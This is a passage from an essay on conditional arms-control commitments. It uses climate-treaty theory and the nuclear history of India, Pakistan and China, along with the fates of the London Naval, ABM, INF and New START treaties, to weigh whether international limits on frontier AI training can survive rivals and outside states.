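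Real conditional pledges tend to be too vague for anyone to trigger. Aklin and colleagues count more than 120 countries whose promises under the Paris Agreement depend partly on foreign money or action. In 2010 the European Union offered to raise its 2020 target for emissions cuts from 20% to 30% if other countries made comparable efforts. It never decided that they had, and kept the target at 20%. Because of this vagueness, Heitzig and colleagues want conditions to be numerical.

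### Treaty clauses that let some states start

Treaties have long had ways to take effect before everyone joins. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American governments opened for signature in 1967, bans nuclear weapons from their region. By default, it would bind a state only after every country in the region had ratified it, outside powers had ratified two protocols, and the members had accepted international inspections. But any state could waive these conditions, in whole or in part, and bind itself at once. Mexico did so, and by 1969 the treaty was in force for eleven states, enough to set up its supervising agency.

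Brazil ratified in 1968 and Chile in 1974, but neither used the waiver, so the treaty did not yet bind them. Argentina, Brazil's main rival and the other country in the region with an advanced nuclear programme, didn't ratify. All three accepted the treaty in full in 1994, a few years after Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. Brazil had formally insisted for 26 years that every state in the region must join, but it dropped that condition before Cuba joined in 2002. The waiver let Mexico go ahead without Brazil, which came in because of its settlement with Argentina.

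Many other treaties have a *minimum participation rule*, which brings them into force once a set number or share of states has joined. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, at least 55 countries had to ratify, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36%, refused. The protocol could still take effect without it, but Australia had also stayed out, and the remaining industrialised countries accounted for about 62%. Russia had about 17%, so the threshold could not be met without it. Russia ratified in late 2004, after securing a larger allowance for its forests and European support for its entry into the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

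A climate treaty can sensibly take effect once its members account for a set share of emissions, because a tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from. A share of computing power would be a poor trigger for a treaty between rivals. Suppose the United States has 70% of the world's AI chips, China has 15% and everyone else has 15% (these figures are invented). A treaty that needed 80% could take effect without China, which would leave the United States holding back while its main rival kept building AI. Only a threshold above 85% would rule this out, and then the United States and China couldn't start alone either. It would be simpler to name the essential states and also require a certain number of others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did this. It needed the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union plus 40 others, and it took effect in 1970 although China and France did not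 join until 1992.

A cap can also rise if an outsider builds, as under the escalator clause of the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Suppose A and B limit training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP, and C, which has not signed, trains a model with three times as much. A similar clause would let A and B go up to C's level but no higher. Finke's plan lets a worried signatory only stay or leave with four months' notice. With a rising cap, A and B could match C while continuing to inspect each other.

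The device suits cases where each state fears falling behind the others. If A and B instead fear a shared danger, it would let them do what they had agreed to prevent once another state had done it. It also lets outsiders decide whether the limit holds. If A wanted more room, it could quietly help C to exceed the cap. A and B could also argue for months about what C had trained, since a training run is much easier to hide than a battleship. A narrower clause might let only B respond to C, but A would then have to tolerate a stronger B.

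Members can also keep the agreement short. In one version of Harstad's climate model, a coalition prefers a short agreement while some countries are outside, hoping that more will join the next one, and a long agreement once membership is large. Short agreements discourage investment in clean technology, because a country that has already invested can cut emissions more cheaply and so gets a tougher target in the next negotiation. The lost investment makes staying out less attractive. A short arms agreement might instead encourage investment, since states could build up before each renewal to have more to bargain with. Members of a two-year AI agreement, for example, would have a reason to buy chips in the second year.

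### A treaty triggered by danger

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Otto Barten and Samuel Martin proposed in 2025, has a different kind of condition. Above a set level of training compute, developers would have to accept rigorous oversight, including audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would supervise the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable.

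The trigger for a pause is therefore the level of risk from AI, not another state's restraint. A promise that depends on a rival's restraint protects a state from falling behind that rival. One that depends on the level of risk lets governments postpone the burdensome part of the agreement until there is evidence that they need it. This might even help governments that disagree about the danger to sign the same text. Those that think the warnings are exaggerated will expect never to have to pause, while those that believe them will expect the protection to come in time.

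But a danger trigger does nothing about the outsider. If the institutes ordered a pause while a capable state was building outside the treaty, each member would face the same choice as B when C builds. The temptation to ignore the order would also be strongest then, because systems powerful enough to cause alarm would be worth the most to whoever finished them first. Governments would also fight over the test itself, since a country in the lead could gain from a low estimate of the risk and a country behind from a high one.

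A single promise could depend on both conditions. China might promise to accept a pause if the institutes find a certain dangerous ability and the United States has accepted the same rule. This would be a conditional commitment in Heitzig and colleagues' sense, with each side's promise also depending on the danger being found.

### From a shared good to a rivalry

Some of the climate theory carries over to rivals. A state that fears another benefits when the other holds back, just as a country benefits when others cut their emissions. But a state's restraint might harm its allies. Japan and South Korea rely on American nuclear forces for protection, so American restraint might make them less safe, and Pakistan might feel the same about Chinese restraint. This violates the assumption that nobody is ever harmed by another's contribution, and it can also make the register fail. Suppose X, which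 relies on Y's protection, promises to hold back only if Y keeps building, and Y promises to hold back if X does. If Y builds, X must hold back, so Y must hold back too, which releases X, which in turn releases Y. No set of promises is consistent. The register only works if more restraint by others never makes a state offer less.

Oechssler also assumes that players care only about the total the others contribute, because this keeps the conditions short. In a chain, it matters who contributes. A large British cut in warheads would do little to reassure India if China made none. States can name one another in their conditions, and Oechssler notes that the theory could allow for this, but the lists would become long and the mechanism unwieldy.

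The theory also requires an outcome that everyone prefers to the present one, and a state that expects to win may see none. Suppose victory in a race is worth 10 and defeat nothing, and equal restraint is worth 6 to each of two states. If the leader has a 70% chance of winning, racing is worth 7 to it and 3 to the other, so the leader will refuse equal restraint. Both would do better under unequal limits that kept part of the lead and were worth 7.5 to the leader and 4.5 to the other. Matching promises at different rates could produce that kind of bargain, although in the experiment by Helland and colleagues, people responded badly to a leader who took too much of the gain.

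Enforcement is the biggest gap. In the simplest game that Heitzig and colleagues describe, two countries with no agreement each cut emissions by 30% and get a payoff of 0.721. If both cut by 60%, each gets 0.748. By the same formula, a country that promises 60% but cuts only 30% gets 0.775, while its partner, which keeps its promise, gets 0.694. Cheating therefore adds 0.027 to the country's payoff, as much as cooperating did, and leaves its partner worse off than with no agreement.

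In climate policy, one year's cheating does little damage, and the victim can stop cooperating the next year. A country that cheats in an AI race may gain an advantage the victim can't take back. Having to do extra penance later, as Berta did, would barely reduce what a country gained by secretly training a far stronger system, and by then it might be strong enough to refuse. It would gain most when everyone else was keeping their promises. The promises could therefore fail even after the conditions in the register had been met and every state had entered safely.

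Heitzig and colleagues expect national laws to do much of the enforcing, with citizens and campaign groups able to go to court. That is plausible for a carbon target in a country with independent courts, but much less so for a secret military project. American judges often defer to the government on national security, and Congress can repeal its own laws. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so an American president would be unlikely to rely much on them. Heitzig and colleagues accept that weak laws would need monitoring and sanctions "as in any form of treaty". For frontier AI that means roughly the same data-centre inspections that a core agreement would need, though the register can still spare states a negotiation over who goes first.

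Time is also a problem. In the climate simulations, countries make new promises every five years, and Oechssler warns that his process may be rather slow in some games. If Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, a process that needs many rounds could finish after the race is over. Conditional promises are better suited to steps that others can observe and that do a state little harm if a rival cheats, such as reporting the largest data centres. States could then use the record of kept promises to decide whether to risk more.

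A precise condition is useful information even where nobody would trust a binding promise. Trump has said that he doesn't want rules that would leave the United States behind China, but he has not said which Chinese limits would be enough or what he would do in return. India could state what Chinese restraint would lead it to limit its own missiles. A government might have good reasons to keep such terms vague, since precise ones would show a rival what the government fears most. But if it blames a third state for decades and never says what that state would have to do, its own restraint may not depend on that state.

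## The view that the links are weak or serve as excuses

When Indian leaders say that China's weapons oblige India to build its own, they seem to mean that India would stop if China did. Sceptics doubt this because they think governments build weapons largely for prestige, for votes or to satisfy their own scientists and generals, and then blame a rival because national security is the most respectable reason. If so, the rival could stop building and get no restraint in return. A state might also hold back for its own reasons while its rivals kept building.

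The yes-or-no model can include such motives. C gained 2 from restraint, so it held back only if its losses to B and D were at most 2. If building also brings C's government a domestic benefit worth 1, C will still hold back when both neighbours do. If that benefit is 3, C will build even when both neighbours hold back. C's leaders could give the same speech about B and D in either case, so the speech is poor evidence of their motives.

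A link is *real* if the rival's restraint would be enough to make a state restrain itself, *weak* if it would make only a modest difference to that state's decision, and a *pretext* if it would make no difference.

### Bombs and domestic politics

The usual history of nuclear weapons describes a chain reaction in which China armed against the United States, India against China and Pakistan against India. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out that this history relies on two weak kinds of evidence. The first is statements by leaders, who have an interest in claiming that they acted for the nation's safety. The second is timing, which is weak evidence because a historian who works backwards from a decision to build can usually find a threat that came before it.

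Sagan proposed two further explanations. Weapons programmes can serve people inside the state, such as scientists who want funding or politicians who want support. Weapons can also symbolise modernity and standing. He thought each explanation fitted some countries well and others badly.

India was Sagan's best example of domestic politics shaping nuclear policy. China tested its first bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. If fear of China had driven Indian policy, one would expect India to have rushed to build a bomb or searched hard for a nuclear protector, but Sagan found that it did neither. American intelligence thought India could test a bomb by 1967 or 1968. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri thought an arsenal too expensive, while Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied for one using a cost estimate that left out the reactors. Shastri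 agreed to a secret project to bring India within six months of a "peaceful" nuclear explosion, but Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, cancelled it.

Indira Gandhi approved a nuclear test in 1974 after consulting a few advisers and scientists. The defence minister heard of the final decision ten days before the explosion and the foreign minister 48 hours before. Nobody asked the armed forces how they might use the bomb. Gandhi's popularity had collapsed during a recession, and it rose by a third in the month after the test.

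Sagan admits that nobody knows why Gandhi approved India's 1974 nuclear test. A small group can act out of fear as well as ambition, and her rise in the polls doesn't show that she approved the test for that reason. His evidence is stronger against the view that India responded automatically to China than it is for any particular alternative. Indian advocates of a bomb would also have had a much weaker case if China hadn't had one. This fits a weak link, in which China's test started the debate in India and the debate's end depended on domestic politics.

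Cases where the threat went away would be better evidence, but there are few of them and their outcomes differ. South Africa built six bombs, which President F.W. de Klerk later said was a response to the Soviet threat and the Cuban troops in Angola. It halted the programme in 1989, as the Cold War was ending, and destroyed the bombs in 1991. Restraint followed once the condition had been met, though the white government was also about to negotiate a transfer of power and may not have wanted its successors to inherit the bombs. In 1960, American politicians demanded more missiles because they believed the Soviet Union was well ahead. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it was well behind, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

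### What India said, and to whom

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 counts as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested before 1967. China qualified, but India could join only by renouncing the bomb. On 27 May 1998, two weeks after India tested five nuclear devices, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee explained to Parliament why India had refused to join (Acronym Institute, *India Nuclear Tests, 11 & 13 May*, 1998). He said that in 1965 India and other non-aligned states had proposed that the nuclear powers give up their arsenals if everyone else agreed not to acquire any, but the nuclear powers wouldn't accept this. India then sought security guarantees, he said, but the countries it approached could not give the assurances it wanted.

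Sagan tells the second part differently. According to him, Indian officials rejected guarantees from a single power as incompatible with non-alignment, and publicly doubted that any guarantee could be credible. In both versions, India's signature depended on more than China's conduct. India wanted all the nuclear powers to disarm, so an offer from China alone could not have met its demand. India also stayed outside the treaty for about 20 years without building an arsenal, so it held back even though its condition was unmet. Its refusal to sign therefore supports only a weak link to China.

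The best-known statement of the link is Vajpayee's letter to President Bill Clinton, sent as the tests began. Without naming China, Vajpayee described "an overt nuclear weapon state on our borders" that had attacked India in 1962 and had helped another neighbour, plainly Pakistan, to acquire the bomb covertly. American officials leaked the letter, which angered Beijing and, according to Outlook India's *Rogue Letter*, baffled Indian diplomats.

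India gave other audiences different reasons for the tests. After the UN Security Council criticised them, an Indian press release stated that they were "not directed against any country" and that the biggest threat to peace was the nuclear powers' refusal to disarm, though it also mentioned the weapons deployed around India. In Parliament, Vajpayee said that India "need not have gone in for" the tests if the nuclear powers had responded to its earlier proposals. He also called nuclear status "India's due, the right of one-sixth of human-kind", a claim that a Chinese freeze would not have addressed.

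Still, Vajpayee was making the China argument long before he put it to Clinton. Oak (2026) quotes him urging an earlier government to consider making a bomb. He argued that China's weapon would upset the regional balance, and he told ministers not to talk to him of morality or Gandhi. He probably did believe in the threat, but he had believed in it for decades, so it can't explain why India tested in May 1998.

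Gaurav Kampani (1998), in *From Existential to Minimum Deterrence*, argued that no worsening threat could explain India's 1998 nuclear tests. India and China had shelved their border dispute and agreed measures to build confidence, and relations were good enough for India to withdraw some of its mountain divisions. The two previous prime ministers said there had been no threat to national security when their coalition left office that March. Kampani attributed the tests to an alliance between Vajpayee's Hindu-nationalist party, which wanted to be seen as India's natural party of government, and a nuclear establishment that wanted money and prestige. In Parliament, the opposition politician and former finance minister P. Chidambaram accused the government of having "invented" a threat to win the next election.

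The timing fits more than one explanation. A.P.J. Abdul Kalam, the government's chief defence scientist, said he received the order 30 days before the tests. That was about three weeks after Vajpayee took office and five days after Pakistan tested a new longer-range missile. But Kampani also reports that the previous Congress government authorised tests in the winter of 1995, when neither Vajpayee's party nor that missile was a factor.

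Kampani's article also contains evidence of an earlier, real link. He reports that Rajiv Gandhi ordered scientists to turn India's nuclear devices into usable weapons in 1988, as a hedge against nuclear threats in the region. Rajagopalan, in the Indian paper for Einhorn and Sidhu, wrote that Pakistan's progress in the 1980s had forced India to act. Pakistan may therefore have mattered more than China in the decision that gave India an arsenal. The 1998 tests mostly made public what India already had, and their link to China looks weaker than Vajpayee claimed in his letter.

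### Pakistan's offers

In the 1970s and 1980s Pakistan proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South Asia, a joint renunciation of nuclear weapons, mutual inspections, and signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the same time as India. India declined, objecting that a regional deal would leave out China. On paper this is a clear chain of conditional restraint, since Pakistan would stop if India did and India would not stop while China had nuclear weapons.

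But Pakistan gave up nothing by making its offers. Its leaders could be nearly certain that India would refuse, and they kept enriching uranium in the meantime. The Pakistani paper for Einhorn and Sidhu states that Pakistan developed its deterrent in response to India's 1974 test, but Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gathered his scientists to launch the programme in January 1972, weeks after India's army helped to split the country in two. South Asian Voices, a website on the region's security, describes Pakistan's nuclear forces as a counter to India's conventional superiority. The Pakistani paper itself notes with concern that India's defence spending rose from four times Pakistan's in 1998 to almost seven times by 2016. Signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not have reduced the size of India's army. By 2010 Pakistan had changed its terms and would join the treaty only as a recognised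 nuclear power.

Pakistan's offers are closer to a pretext than to a real link, though India never tested them. It could have done so without waiting for China, for example by accepting mutual inspections. India and Pakistan have made smaller agreements without China. They promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every year since the early 1990s, through several crises.

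Pakistan's dependence on India is hardest to doubt in nuclear testing. Pakistan had been able to build a bomb since the 1980s but first tested one on 28 May 1998 (Clinton, 1998, *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting the Detonation of a Nuclear Device*), 17 days after India's first explosions that month. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif went ahead although the United States had offered aid if he refrained and threatened sanctions if he didn't. He was also under great pressure at home to match India, but that pressure existed because India had tested, so the link was real.

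### The ban on fissile material

In his letter to Clinton, Vajpayee said India was ready to negotiate a proposed treaty that would stop countries from making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. His conditions did not include Chinese restraint, which is odd if India's arsenal depended mainly on China's. He may have thought the offer was safe, since the talks had been stalled for years.

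Pakistan has blocked the talks since 2009 at the Conference on Disarmament, which still works by consensus. It objects that India already has much more fissile material and that a ban on new production would freeze the gap. Pakistan thinks the US-India civil nuclear deal made this worse. Since 2008 India has been able to import uranium for its power stations, which leaves more of its own for bombs. Pakistan wants a treaty that also covers existing stocks.

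This supports a real link, and it is more convincing than the earlier offers because Pakistan has accepted diplomatic isolation to maintain its position. The demand also fits the danger that Pakistan describes. But an Indian promise to stop production wouldn't satisfy it, because Pakistan objects to the material India has already made. Pakistan's veto may also be convenient for other states such as China, which has never formally declared that it has stopped making fissile material for weapons and faces little pressure to do so while the talks are blocked.

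### Restraint while rivals carried on

India did not test a nuclear device between 1974 and 1998, even though its rival China carried out about 30 tests in that period. George Perkovich, a historian of India's nuclear programme, told ThePrint that Indian leaders expected another test to bring more sanctions and judged that India would lose more than it gained.

By 27 May 1998, India had announced a voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing. Pakistan tested the next day and again on the 30th, but India kept to its moratorium. Pakistan declared its own in June. In the Lahore agreement of February 1999, each country confirmed its moratorium but kept the right to test if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Neither has tested since, although North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017.

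India's moratorium is therefore evidence of only a weak link, at least to Pakistan. India also gave up little by stopping. Indian scientists said that the five explosions had given them the data to simulate new designs on computers, and India's later access to foreign uranium depended partly on its not testing. Pakistan's moratorium is harder to classify. Its officials have often said that Pakistan won't be the first in the region to resume, and in 2016 it offered India a joint ban, which India did not take up. India hasn't tested again, so nobody knows whether Pakistan would again follow.

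### Warheads since China began its build-up

If the chain operates strongly, a large Chinese build-up should push India, and then Pakistan, to build more warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates each year how many warheads every nuclear-armed state held in January. The latest estimates are in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, and older figures come from earlier yearbooks. The American figure for 2026 is the lower end of the range that *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (The News, 2026) gives for the American and Russian stockpiles. All the figures leave out retired warheads.

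| January | United States | China | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3,800 | 320 | 150 | 160 |
| 2023 | 3,700 | 410 | 164 | 170 |
| 2025 | 3,700 | 600 | 180 | 170 |
| 2026 | 3,700 | 620 | 190 | 170 |

China's stockpile has almost doubled in six years. If India's had grown in proportion, it would now be about 290 warheads, and Pakistan's about 310. India's and Pakistan's growth slowed as China's sped up. In January 2016 SIPRI put China at 260 warheads, India at 100 to 120 and Pakistan at 110 to 130. From then until 2020, India and Pakistan each added roughly ten a year. Since 2020 India has added about seven a year and Pakistan fewer than two, while China has added 50 a year. The first link isn't visible in the stockpile figures either, because the American stockpile barely changed while China's grew.

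India's choice of weapons looks more like a response to China. Kristensen and Korda note that over the past decade India has put more resources into longer-range weapons apparently aimed at China, though the rivalry with Pakistan still heavily influences its planning. In 2024 India tested a missile that can reportedly carry several warheads. Pakistan is developing one too, but has had few successful tests. India may therefore be responding to China's capabilities and to the range its own missiles need, without trying to match the size of China's arsenal.

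The comparison has several limits. The warhead counts are estimates, based largely on how much fissile material each country has probably made and how many launchers analysts can see, so a change of five or ten warheads may mean nothing. Governments also respond slowly. Analysts found China's new missile silos only in 2021, and if India decided then to expand plutonium production, the extra warheads might not appear until the 2030s. India might have stopped at 150 warheads if China had stayed at 320, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

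Even a perfect match would not prove a link, because both countries could be replacing old weapons or giving in to the same kind of lobbying. Kristensen and Korda list both among the causes of modernisation, along with the lack of treaties, but suggest that the most important is the wish to keep a force that can survive a first strike as adversaries improve theirs. Growth is also an imperfect guide to restraint, because a country that doesn't speed up when its rival does might still refuse to stop unless the rival stops.

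### Why few dominoes fell

Many governments expected China's bomb in 1964 to set off a cascade. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that supports arms reduction, notes that the first five nuclear states took almost 20 years to appear and that the next 40 years added only five more, one of which, South Africa, later disarmed. None of the enemies that surrounded Israel when it acquired the bomb in the late 1960s has one today. The group warns that the "myth" of a domino effect gives other states an excuse. Their leaders can say that a neighbour's bomb leaves them no choice, even though most states in that position have found an alternative.

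By Sagan's count, about 30 countries could have built a bomb quickly by 1996. Philipp Bleek's 2010 doctoral thesis at Georgetown University, subtitled *Why Nuclear Dominoes Rarely Fall*, argued that proliferation rarely leads to more proliferation. In 2014 he and Eric Lorber published a statistical study of countries since 1945, with a detailed case study of South Korea. They found that states with a security guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

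Sonali Singh and Christopher Way's 2004 study of 154 countries from 1945 to 2000 reported that states facing serious external threats were more likely to go nuclear, as were richer states and those without a great-power protector. But such a threat may come from a long dispute or a rival's large army, as in Pakistan's case, so the result doesn't show that states respond to a rival's nuclear weapons.

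The political scientist Nicholas Miller offers the main challenge to the sceptics. He studied the aftermath of the Chinese test and concluded that scholars had gone too far in rejecting the domino theory. He accepts that only India acquired an arsenal in response, but argues that other countries reacted too, and that they failed to acquire arsenals to a significant extent because the United States saw the danger and worked to stop them. Taiwan began a secret weapons programme after the test, and American pressure closed it down in the 1970s and again in 1988.

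Miller (2014), in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, gives statistical evidence that countries that depended on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after it adopted sanctions policies in the late 1970s. He argues that the sanctions it imposed mostly failed because the threat had already deterred the states that sanctions would hurt most. His case studies of Pakistan and Taiwan suggest that a credible threat can also stop a programme already under way, if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

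Miller's argument could become impossible to refute, since he could count any state that built nuclear weapons as a fallen domino and credit Washington with stopping any state that didn't. Records of programmes that began and then stopped under pressure, like Taiwan's, guard against this. It is harder to decide what counts as a response. India had no secret arsenal until about 1990, 26 years after the Chinese test. Miller counts India as a domino, while Sagan would say that such a long delay shows the test had little influence on India's decision.

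If Miller is right, counting nuclear states understates the links between them, because a protector may stop a state that badly wants to respond to a rival. But the protector must care enough to act. In the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan and, according to South Asian Voices, ignored intelligence that China was helping Pakistan build a bomb.

### "We cannot stop unless they do"

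Weak links would be partly good news for AI. In the four-state model, A and B could keep a deal without C and D because B's loss to C was only 1. If C had persuaded everyone that the loss was 4, A and B might never have tried. Similarly, if Washington and Beijing overestimate how much each fears third countries, they may pass up a limit that they could have kept between them. Weak links would also make a partial deal less likely to unravel if another country kept building.

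If the links are weak, a partial deal may be harder to start. If a government wants advanced AI for growth, prestige or the support of its technology companies, a rival's restraint won't be enough to stop it. A pause by the other side would not change Trump's dislike of regulation or Gao Wen's view that development is "paramount". Weak links also don't reduce the shared danger. If a third country's system escaped control, other countries would face much the same danger whether or not their restraint had depended on that country.

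Sagan described weapons scientists and officers who encouraged exaggerated views of foreign threats because their budgets depended on them. An AI company that would lose revenue under a cap has a similar interest in warning about China. The warning may still be true, so it needs checking, and the nuclear record suggests ways to check it.

One way to check whether a rival is the real reason for a decision is to ask who made it. India's defence and foreign ministers had almost no part in the 1974 nuclear test, which is strange for a decision about an enemy. If a government rejected limits on AI without asking its intelligence agencies how a rival would respond, that would be a similar sign. Another check is whether the argument changes when the facts do. An official who says the United States can't slow down because its lead over China is short should be more willing to slow down if the lead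 doubles. If he then says the lead is too valuable to waste, his view doesn't depend on China's position.

The most direct test of whether a state's restraint depends on its rival's is for the rival to take a limited first step. In 1985 the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, so its testing evidently didn't depend on Soviet testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. In June 1963, by contrast, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others didn't, and within two months the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests.

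Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks a state's condition is equally likely to be real or a pretext. A state with a real condition will match a modest step 70% of the time, and a state with a pretext will do so 20% of the time, for show. If the state doesn't match the step, the chance that its condition is a pretext rises from 50% to about 73%, and after a second refusal to about 88%. If the state matches the first step, the chance that the condition is real rises to about 78%.

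The test works only if the step addresses the state's actual condition. Indian promises about future plutonium would not sway Pakistan, which worries about the plutonium India already holds. China's main grievance over AI seems to be American limits on chips, so Beijing might not respond to a brief American pause in training even if Chinese restraint depended on American conduct. An offer to relax some chip controls in return for a specific Chinese limit would test that better, but the United States would also lose more if the condition turned out to be an excuse.

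## Have outsiders broken agreements between other states?

A government that wants to leave a treaty can blame a country outside it, just as a government that wants a bomb can blame a rival. So the fate of treaties that bound some rivals and left others free is better evidence than what leaders said about them. An outsider would probably cause trouble if it could approach the agreed limit before a party's notice period ran out, which is the danger behind Finke's four months, or if it threatened a party directly.

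### The London Naval Treaty

Five countries signed the London Naval Treaty in April 1930, but Part III, which capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines, bound only the United States, Britain and Japan. France refused naval parity with Italy, and Italy would accept nothing less, so both stayed out of Part III. This mattered most to Britain, which had to think about the French and Italian fleets as well as the American and Japanese ones. Counting boats under construction, France already had more submarine tonnage than the treaty allowed Britain, the United States or Japan.

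Under Article 21, the escalator clause, a party could announce an increase in its own tonnage if it believed, even without the others' agreement, that new ships built by a country outside Part III materially affected its security. The other two parties could then increase theirs in proportion.

In 1936 Britain used the escalator clause of the 1930 London Naval Treaty to keep old destroyers that it should have scrapped. The treaty had only months left by then, and French and Italian shipbuilding explains little of why it was not renewed. Japan, which was a party to the treaty, had ended hopes of renewal. Japanese naval officers had long resented limits that kept their fleet smaller than the American and British ones, and in 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi after he overruled his naval staff to accept the London terms. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave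 the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and in January 1936 it walked out of the conference that was supposed to replace both treaties.

Japan then became the outsider. The original parties to the replacement treaty of 1936 were only the United States, France and Britain, according to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons. In 1938, after Japan refused to say whether it was building larger ones, the three parties raised the limit to 45,000. Japan was building two battleships of more than 60,000 tons and hid their size until well into the war. Raising the limit kept the treaty alive for another year, but the parties had based the new limit on a guess about Japan's ships.

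### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to almost no defences against long-range missiles. From 1974 each could have only one site, with up to 100 interceptors. Each side could therefore expect its missiles to get through, so it had less reason to build more.

Americans worried about the missiles that outsiders might build. No outsider was close to having missile defences. In July 1998 a commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld told Congress that North Korea or Iran could threaten the United States with a missile within about five years of deciding to build one. The following month North Korea fired a rocket over Japan. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in December 2001, and the United States left in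 June 2002.

North Korea first tested a missile of intercontinental range in 2017, so the United States acted on a forecast 15 years before the threat arrived. But many Republicans had wanted to leave the treaty since Ronald Reagan proposed a missile shield in 1983, and by 2001 Russia was too poor for an arms race. President Bill Clinton had also tried to amend the treaty to allow a limited defence, but Russia refused, so a more flexible treaty might have survived the North Korean threat.

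The American exit also led Russia to abandon START II, a treaty to cut warheads and ban land-based missiles with multiple warheads. When the Russian parliament approved START II in 2000, it made Russia's consent depend on the ABM Treaty. The day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never taken effect. Parliament had written the condition into law two years earlier, so it is hard to call it a pretext invented afterwards. American fear of North Korea thus helped to lose the United States a limit on Russian missiles.

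Putin later blamed the same American decision for a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed torpedo that he unveiled in 2018. That claim is easier to doubt, since Russian weapons designers may have wanted to build both anyway. But in 2026 American officials cited the two weapons as a reason not to extend the last treaty limiting Russian and American arsenals.

### Russia's violation and China's missiles

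The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is harder to judge, because one party was violating it while an outsider legally kept missiles that it banned. The treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019). China never joined, and in 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of its land-based missile force would violate the treaty if it were a member.

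The United States and Russia had both complained about outsiders long before the INF Treaty ended. Brookings' *The INF Treaty, Russian Compliance and the U.S. Policy Response* recounts that in 2007 Putin proposed the two countries re-examine the treaty in light of other states' missiles, then suggested a global ban. The two governments jointly called on other states to eliminate their missiles, without success. In 2011 John Bolton, a former American official, argued in a newspaper article that the treaty should include more countries or end. He was Trump's national security adviser when Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave.

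The United States' official reason for leaving the INF Treaty was Russia alone. In 2014 it publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile. It gave notice in February 2019 and left on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019). In *Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty* (2019), the defence secretary called the withdrawal "a direct result" of Russian violations.

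Good evidence supports the official account. China had been building these missiles since the 1990s, yet successive American governments had stayed in the treaty. Barack Obama's government stayed even after accusing Russia of violating it. America's NATO allies supported the exit because the Russian missile threatened them, and they would hardly have supported it over missiles in China.

But Trump also said in October 2018 that he was open to a new deal that included China, according to NTD's *After INF Exit, US Asks China to Join Nuclear Treaty*. After he announced the withdrawal, neither Washington nor Moscow tried seriously to save the INF Treaty. The day after the United States left, Esper said he wanted to put missiles the treaty had banned in Asia. The US Army first deployed a launcher for them overseas in 2024, in the Philippines.

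Russia's violation probably made it possible for the United States to leave the treaty, and China's missiles help explain why it made so little effort to stay. If Russia had complied, the treaty would probably have lasted longer, since no American government had tried to leave over China alone. China, which was not a party to the treaty, may also have contributed to the violation. The Congressional Research Service reported speculation that Russia wanted missiles of this range partly to offset China's.

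### New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China, Britain and France were not parties. The treaty allowed one extension, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, arguing that Western support for Ukraine made inspections impossible, but Breaking Defense (2026) reports that both countries continued to observe the caps.

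In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's caps for a year after the treaty expired. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

American officials cited China more openly when New START expired than they had cited any outsider over the INF Treaty. The day after the expiry, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, called China's unconstrained build-up "the crux of the problem" and a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate", in a speech reproduced in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote in *The next era of nuclear arms control* (2026) that China's expansion had made agreements between the United States and Russia obsolete.

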